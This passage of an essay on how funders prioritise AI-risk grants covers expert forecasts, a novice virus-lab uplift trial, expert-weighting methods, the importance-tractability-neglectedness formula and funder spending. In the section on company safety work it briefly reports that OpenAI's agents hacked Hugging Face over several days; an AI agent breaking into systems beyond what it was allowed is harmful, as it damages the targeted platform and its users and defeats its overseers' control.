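The 77 forecasters also predicted the result of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had mid-2025 language models, some with their biological safeguards removed.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
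|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a small benefit from AI, but it is strong evidence against the 27 percent that the median forecaster expected. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and later models are much more capable.

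Experts had thus underestimated how well AI would do on a written test about laboratory work, then overestimated how much it would help beginners in an actual laboratory. After seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts, participants lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and their estimates moved closer together. They were right to revise their estimates in response to evidence, but the estimates converged partly because participants had seen one another's forecasts.

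### Weighting experts by test questions

If some experts judge better than others, a survey could give the better judges' answers more weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed the best-known method, often called the classical model. Besides the survey's main questions, experts answer test questions from their field, commonly ten or more, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know.

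For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true answer should fall below these values 5, 50 and 95 percent of the time, respectively. On 20 test questions, about 18 of the true answers should fall between a well-calibrated expert's low and high values. An expert with only nine in that range is badly overconfident.

Cooke's method calculates how probable results at least as bad would be if the expert were perfectly calibrated, and uses that as a calibration score. It also measures how informative the expert's ranges are, since anyone can capture the truth by giving enormous ones. The weight is

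weight ∝ calibration × information

Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Calibration usually affects the weights most because it can vary by many orders of magnitude between experts. As a result, one or two people often get most of the weight.

Weighting experts by their performance on test questions has a fairly good record. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, reviewed 33 professional studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and information. The advantage came from narrower ranges. Calibration alone was somewhat worse than with equal weights, so a funder who mainly fears overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

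Applying the method to a risk-by-stage matrix would require experts to give ranges for measurable quantities, because a score from 1 to 5 can't be checked against a true answer. The test questions would also have to resemble the real ones. Domain experts did better than superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions but worse on the laboratory trial, so the choice of test questions could decide whose opinions dominate the matrix.

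Parry and colleagues' results give an idea of how much weighting by accuracy could change a risk estimate. The 15 people who predicted the trial most accurately gave a median estimate of 0.18 percent for the outbreak risk, compared with 0.3 percent for the whole group. The difference is noticeable but small relative to the spread of opinion, since the middle half of the group's estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent. In the 2022 tournament, weighting by accuracy would probably have changed the long-term risk estimates very little, because forecasters' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how worried they were.

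### Structured judgement and its critics

Defenders of expert scoring can fairly point out that without a survey, a funder still relies on judgement, usually that of a few staff members whose reasons may never be written down. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments comparing Delphi with other ways of combining judgements. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. They were more accurate than simple averages of separate answers in twelve studies and less accurate in two, again with two ties. Most of these experiments used questions whose answers could be looked up or soon observed, so they support the procedure more than any particular estimate of catastrophe.

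Large forecasting platforms have a good general record too. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which events mostly happened about as often as the forecasts implied. The exceptions included some highly consequential areas, where the forecasts were systematically biased.

Structured methods also reveal disagreements that a single recommendation would hide. In a Forecasting Research Institute project, worried and sceptical participants worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. They still disagreed widely afterwards, but a funder can watch for those answers. A matrix could include a similar list of questions for each disputed cell.

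Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, thinks numbers of this kind do harm. In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), he argues that charts and simulations give predictions of doom an "illusory objectivity". He compares these predictions with 1970s forecasts that overpopulation would lead to mass famine and environmental collapse. Once experts have turned a political question into a technical one, other people lose their say in it, even though the decision affects them and depends on values as well as facts.

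Recht also argues that accurate predictions about AI shouldn't impress anyone, because writers took them from the plans of companies with trillions of dollars to spend. Todd's scorecard gives this some support, since the company leaders were only slightly too optimistic and their six-month predictions tended to come true within six to 18 months. Knowing a company's plans may help predict what it will build, but it helps much less in predicting whether the result will cause a catastrophe.

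The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can check an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe in time. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10 percent, another puts it at 1 percent, and none happens. The first expert gave that outcome a probability of 90 percent and the second gave it 99 percent, so the evidence favours the second by only 1.1 to 1. For the two estimates of epidemic risk, 0.3 and 1.5 percent a year, it would take about 190 years without such an epidemic to favour the lower one by ten to one.

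A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring the 10 percent forecast by ten to one, but it would come too late to help the funder, and after an existential catastrophe there might be nobody left to score the forecasts. The critics are therefore largely right about the later columns of a matrix, where the most serious risks tend to be. Their case is weaker for the column on today's systems, because fraud losses, laboratory trials and security incidents can show within a year or two that an expert's view of AI was wrong.

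Part of an importance score is a value judgment rather than a prediction. Whether a permanent dictatorship is worse than a million deaths depends on what people value, and a record of accurate forecasting doesn't make someone an authority on that question. Surveys could ask experts only for the probabilities of defined harms and leave funders to decide openly how much each harm matters.

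## From scores to funding decisions

Even an accurate importance score measures only the size of a problem, and a funder needs to know how much good the next dollar would do. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks that quantity into three ratios:

good done / extra dollar =
(good done / % of problem solved)
× (% of problem solved / % increase in resources)
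× (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

Importance is the good done per % of the problem solved, tractability is the % of the problem solved per % increase in resources, and neglectedness is the % increase in resources per extra dollar. When the three are multiplied, "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. Cotton-Barratt developed this version in late 2014, according to Pablo (2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum.

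A matrix score can supply only the first ratio in the formula, and only if it measures expected harm. If a cell represents a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, solving 1 percent of the problem lowers that chance by 0.1 percentage points. A score of 4 out of 5 can't go into the formula until someone decides how much harm a 4 represents. 80,000 Hours handles this by using scales on which every two-point increase represents a tenfold increase in the quantity, so adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities, because log(AB) = log A + log B.

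*Against neglectedness*, a post on the same forum, criticizes the formula because tractability is undefined if nobody has yet worked on a problem, since any spending would be an infinite percentage increase. This is awkward for a matrix because a funder may be especially interested in the cells where nobody is working. The funder can avoid the problem by asking directly what share of the problem the next $10 million would solve, which merges the last two ratios into one. The IAPS survey's tractability question came close to this.

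The post also objects, correctly, that the middle terms cancel, so their values don't affect the answer. Splitting the calculation can still help if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole, as current spending often is. Spending also varies enormously. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending at about $300 billion for global health and under $100 million for factory farming. Tractability probably varies less. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues for the limit in its title by assuming that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending achieves about the same amount. Good spending figures might therefore improve a funder's ranking more than another round of expert scores.

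Those figures have to cover the same problem as the score. If a funder divided one cell's importance by spending on the whole row, the cell would look more crowded than it is. 80,000 Hours also warns that narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones, because people can define them around the most promising work. Malaria looks more pressing than global health for this reason, and a matrix with finely divided rows would contain many similarly narrow problems.

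### Two cells compared

In this invented example, a funder has $10 million to spend on one of two cells.

| Invented figures | Misalignment at human-level AI | Concentration of power under superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 10% | 1% |
| Share of that risk removed by the next $10 million | 0.1% | 2% |
| Reduction in risk, in percentage points | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Money already going to the problem | $1 billion | $20 million |

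Misalignment is ten times as important as concentration of power, but the grant does twice as much good if it goes to concentration of power, because that problem is 50 times as neglected. An extra $10 million raises spending on misalignment by 1 percent and spending on concentration of power by 50 percent. Concentration of power is less tractable, since each 1 percent increase in spending solves only 0.04 percent of the problem, compared with 0.1 percent for misalignment.

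The columns add another factor, the chance that work done now will still apply when the stage it targets arrives. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical safety research, Coefficient Giving expects that many techniques that might make early transformative AI safe will later break down, because they rely on the AI being unable to outsmart people completely.

Suppose the work on misalignment has a 90 percent chance of still applying and the work on concentration of power has a 30 percent chance. The expected reductions become 0.009 and 0.006 percentage points, so misalignment is now the better choice. Concentration of power stays ahead only if its chance is more than half that of misalignment.

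It is easy to count the same doubt twice here. An expert who says that a grant removes 2 percent of a risk may already have allowed for the work becoming obsolete, and the 1 percent risk may already allow for superintelligence never arriving. Whoever collects the estimates has to specify what each figure should assume.

### How funders choose

Coefficient Giving applies importance, neglectedness and tractability as general criteria, without the ratios. It uses them to choose whole causes, such as AI safety or farm animal welfare, and its *Abundance & Growth* page still lists them. According to its older account, *Cause Selection*, staff talk to a few experts, investigate the promising causes at more length, then hire specialists to find and make the grants.

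In AI, the 2025 call for research shows how much depends on those specialists. Staff listed 21 research areas and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. They named eight areas as favourites and set a high bar for three. They said the list was biased towards areas their evaluators knew and was not meant to show the objectively most important ones.

The call's two motivations covered different capability stages: safety for AI agents near human level, and techniques that could work for superintelligence. But staff didn't score the 21 areas separately for each stage. They gave "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence" a dagger, possibly because they doubted that many applicants would have a good new idea. That would be a judgement about tractability, not about the importance of superintelligence.

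Coefficient Giving also has a team that works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). Its other AI teams each cover a subject and hedge across possible dates. Having a team for short timelines assigns staff to one column of a matrix without requiring anyone to score the cells.

Founders Pledge, which advises donors and runs its own funds, thinks in layers of defence. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* lists three. Prevention makes it less likely that anyone deploys a dangerous system, response keeps a local catastrophe from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from becoming existential. The chance of an existential catastrophe by this route is the product of three probabilities:

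P(local) × P(global, if local) × P(existential, if global)

Multiplying invented probabilities of 50, 20 and 10 percent gives 1 percent. Cutting any of the three by a tenth of its value lowers the result to 0.9 percent, so a funder should look for the layer where that cut costs least, which can't be determined from the sizes of the probabilities.

Founders Pledge argues that resilience is underfunded and probably more tractable than prevention, since people can build on existing ways of managing crises. It gave $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, to study how the US government could detect and respond to threats from advanced AI. It seems plausible that resilience is neglected, but it is harder to accept that every measure on Founders Pledge's list is more tractable than prevention. For example, emergency planners have long experience with power cuts and epidemics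 but no experience resisting manipulation by an AI much smarter than they are.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) uses scores to decide on individual grants. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, one fund manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers then add their own scores. The fund approves a grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Managers can give a negative score to a project that could do harm, for instance by speeding up AI progress. A score for a problem's importance doesn't capture this risk, because an attempt to solve an important problem can still make things worse.

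Averages favour projects that everybody quite likes. A grant that four managers each score 3 would pass either threshold, but one with two 5s and two 0s averages only 2.5. The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its "S-process" to avoid this. The process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, according to the fund's announcement for the first half of 2022. As described in the previous round's announcement, each recommender gives every application a marginal value function, which is a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. Funders then decide how much to defer to each recommender.

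These curves are the closest any of the funders comes to estimating the left side of the formula. The method has also spread. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) reports that it has been used to distribute over $100 million, and that a new platform, Lightcone Commons, uses it for grant rounds about every three months.

None of these funders mentions a risk-by-stage matrix in its public accounts of how it chooses grants, and there is no evidence that such a matrix has influenced a grant.

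### What funders spend, and what nobody has mapped

Spending on AI safety has grown so quickly that any estimate of neglectedness soon goes out of date. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. That is about as much as it directed to all causes in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026).

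Other funders work on a much smaller scale. These figures cover different periods and purposes, so they show only rough sizes.

| Funder or fund | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | AI safety, security and field-building |
| Hewlett Foundation | $100 million over five years from 2026 | Emerging technology and security, including AI threats to infrastructure |
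| Longview Philanthropy | Over $50 million in 2025 | Reducing AI risk |
| Lightcone Commons | $15 million to $25 million in its first round | Mostly shaping advanced AI |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million in initial commitments | Safety research, backed by AI companies and foundations |
| Transformative AI Fund | About $1 million to start | Small, early-stage projects |

The Hewlett, Longview and AI Safety Fund figures come from *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI*, a white paper that the Paris Peace Forum's INTAiC network on AI and cybersecurity published in July 2026. The forum and the French centre CeSIA consulted researchers and funders in ten countries. They found that "no shared map exists" of which work at the intersection of AI safety and cybersecurity has funding, which lacks it, and where the most serious gaps are.

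Without a map, a funder can't fill in the third ratio for these cells. The consultation suggests that work there is scarce because safety funders and cybersecurity funders each support their own field, and proposals that span both fit neither. Respondents also said they adapted their research to the money available rather than to the gaps they thought mattered most. If so, counting existing projects would partly measure what funders prefer to support.

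The white paper's best-known figure is that about $1 of philanthropic money goes to AI safety and security research for every $400 invested in making AI more capable. Safety funding is clearly far smaller, but the exact ratio is too unreliable to use in calculations. The paper's notes put the safety funding at around $200 million a year. At 400 to 1, that implies $80 billion in capability investment, yet the same notes put that investment in the hundreds of billions. Coefficient Giving alone now expects to commit five times the $200 million.

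Paris Peace Forum also reports that funding can be slow. A representative of one American philanthropy said that five months from call to payment was likely the best case. In early 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could complete unaided was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would more than double before researchers received any money. Respondents also described threat scenarios that became obsolete while they were still preparing projects. Even a grant based on the matrix column for the current development stage may therefore no longer apply when the money arrives. Funders can act faster, though. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a mathematics and AI safety institute 12 days after the first conversation.

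*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) cites an estimate that new AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending across all causes. If a small part of that reached AI safety, cells of the matrix that look neglected today could be crowded before AI development reaches their stage.

### Priorities reached by argument

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned Michael Dickens to review the field and find neglected projects. Its summary says the review covers 34 areas and 77 organisations, but Dickens says he first chose two areas, advocacy about existential risk from AI and making transformative AI go well for animals, and looked for projects only within them. He did not use a panel or give scores.

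He chose advocacy mainly because it is neglected. In his view, technical research gets far more money, and many grantmakers already look for its gaps. Policy research also gets more money than persuading governments to act on it, and he cites an estimate from LinkedIn data of three times as many governance researchers as advocates. His top projects were talking to policymakers, drafting legislation, persuading AI companies to train models with more regard for animals, and planning for animal welfare after transformative AI.

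His argument about animals is a short version of the three-factor formula. He supposes a 20 percent chance that AI aligned with human wishes turns out badly for animals, and notes that work on this problem gets much less than 20 percent as much money as AI safety. If the good done by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent, the next dollar does four times as much good on a problem that is one-fifth as important and has one-twentieth of the funding. This holds only if the two problems are equally tractable and the bad outcomes are comparably bad. Readers can see and reject either assumption, which is much harder to do with an average of panel scores.

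Dickens also sorted work by when it would produce results. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at 25 to 75 percent and thought most safety work was better suited to a later arrival. For problems such as the welfare of digital minds, he thought early work adds little if transformative AI can help solve them, and that people have little hope of solving them in time if it can't.

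The second half of that dilemma sets too high a standard for a grant. A funder only needs to remove more risk than the same money would remove elsewhere, even if the problem isn't solved in time. In the invented example, a 2 percent reduction was enough. Dickens was quite uncertain about leaving these problems out and thought the decision deserved more attention.

The weakness of his method is that its results depend so much on the first choice. He doubted he would have recommended any alignment project even if he had looked into them, partly because others know the subject better. The technical specialists in the IAPS survey couldn't have recommended advocacy, because it wasn't on their list. Neither result is much evidence about how the two kinds of work compare.

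In *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026), Todd tried to depend less on his own starting point. He looked for measures that people with very different views of AI would find helpful or at least harmless, then chose those most neglected relative to their upside. He arrived at 11 priorities, from alignment research to air filtration against engineered pandemics. This filter suits a funder who doesn't trust any single forecast, but it would exclude something like an indefinite international pause, which some people consider essential and others harmful, even if the first group is right.

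### Spreading money or concentrating it

The main reason to spread money is that the best opportunities in a cell run out. If returns are logarithmic, the good done by spending x on a cell, and the good done by one more dollar, are

total good = a × ln(x)
good per extra dollar = a / x

where a is larger for cells that are more important or more tractable. A funder does best by giving to the cell with the highest a / x until another cell catches up, and then dividing the money so that they stay level.

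In the two-cell example, before allowing for work becoming obsolete, an extra dollar initially does more good when spent on concentration of power than on misalignment. This advantage shrinks as funding for concentration of power grows, and disappears at about $49 million. The next $29 million should therefore all go to concentration of power. After that, it should get only about 5 cents of each further dollar, with the rest going to misalignment.

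How a funder should divide its money depends on how much it has. A funder with $5 million should give all of it to concentration of power. One with $500 million should give about $51 million to concentration of power and the other $449 million to misalignment, even though the first dollar does more good in concentration of power, the smaller cell. The Transformative AI Fund could reasonably concentrate on one or two gaps, but Coefficient Giving could hardly do so without running out of good projects.

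If three funders each notice the same $29 million gap and fill it without coordinating, concentration of power ends up with $107 million, more than twice what the calculation supports. Lightcone Commons reduces this problem by having funders who want the same project split its cost. A small funder can also look for work that large funders avoid. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* says Founders Pledge does this where large funders' money is too slow or too politically constrained. One of its choices is backchannel diplomacy, unofficial talks between people close to rival governments. Such programmes involving the United States get only $1 million to $4 million a year from philanthropy.

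A field also benefits from having several funders for the same work. The FTX cryptocurrency exchange financed a fund that committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months. When the exchange collapsed in 2022, the fund disappeared and its grantees suddenly lost their support, according to the Paris Peace Forum.

A funder who only wants the greatest expected reduction in risk should back the cell with the best average estimate, however uncertain it is. Spreading money across cells makes sense if the funder also wants to lower the chance of achieving nothing, or if small grants will show which cells are promising. The ARM Fund counts such information as a benefit in itself. Its team, while making grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, was the first to pay for Robert Miles's explanatory videos on AI safety, partly to find out whether they would work.

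Large grants suit projects that achieve almost nothing below a certain size. Half the money for a research laboratory, for example, may buy much less than half the results. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish across a whole problem but may well increase within a single organisation. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. Large grants also save staff time, which Coefficient Giving calls the main limit on its work.

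Funders often defend bold grants as "hits-based giving", which means accepting that most will fail because a few will succeed enormously. This supports taking risks on individual projects, but not putting all the money in one cell of the matrix. A fund that expects nine in ten grants to fail needs to make many of them, and it can spread them across several cells. Resolution's grant is a large bet on one team, but it takes about 16 percent of $1 billion, which leaves most of the year's money for other work.

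Funders can also save money for later columns of the matrix. Founders Pledge's Patient Philanthropy Fund invests donations for use when they can do the most good, perhaps decades from now. Coefficient Giving is moving towards spending sooner, because organisations need time to hire and plan, and it considers money received today worth more than money received in two years. If transformative AI is only a few years away, a fund that waits decades will miss the stages that most of the matrix covers.

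### Work that companies would do anyway

AI companies pay for some safety work because a model that misbehaves can lead to bad publicity, lawsuits and regulation. In 2026, some people in AI safety began arguing that donors should take this into account. A company that cares only about profit will spend on safety until another dollar there earns no more than a dollar spent on making its models more capable. If a donor pays for safety work that the company was about to do, the company saves the money and may spend it on capability, so the grant achieves almost nothing or even does slight harm.

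The argument became more relevant after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. Incidents like this give companies a stronger commercial reason to prevent similar ones. They are most likely to take over work that makes current products behave as intended. They have much less reason to fund alignment methods that only superintelligence would need, ways to verify an international treaty, or campaigns to regulate the companies themselves.

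Displacement can change a ranking as easily as obsolescence. Suppose companies have a 60 percent chance of soon doing the misalignment work in the two-cell example, and a 10 percent chance of doing the work on concentration of power.

| Expected reduction in risk, in percentage points (invented) | Misalignment at human-level AI | Concentration of power under superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Before adjustments | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
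| After the chance that the work still applies (90% and 30%) | 0.0090 | 0.0060 |
| After the chance that companies won't do it (40% and 90%) | 0.0036 | 0.0054 |

Concentration of power is ahead again. The preferred cell has changed twice even though the importance of each cell stayed the same, and a funder would have to guess most of the percentages. A twofold difference in a calculation like this is too small to justify moving much money.

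The table also treats displacement as all or nothing. A grant that brings work forward by six months still helps if the danger falls within those months, which is quite possible when AI is advancing quickly. Companies may keep their research private or design it to make them look safe. Some work is valuable because companies don't control it. Paris Peace Forum notes that independent researchers already depend on developers for access to the models they want to assess, so a company's own tests can't replace an outside evaluation. The displacement argument is strongest against grants for routine safety engineering that a company could do just as well and would publish.

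A bolder version of this argument is that donors should also avoid work that prevents small, visible incidents, because such incidents frighten governments into acting before a larger one. This is much harder to accept, because the harm to people is certain, while the political response might be weak, badly designed or absent. Funders can prepare for incidents while still trying to prevent them, for example by paying people to draft legislation that a government could pass after the next one.
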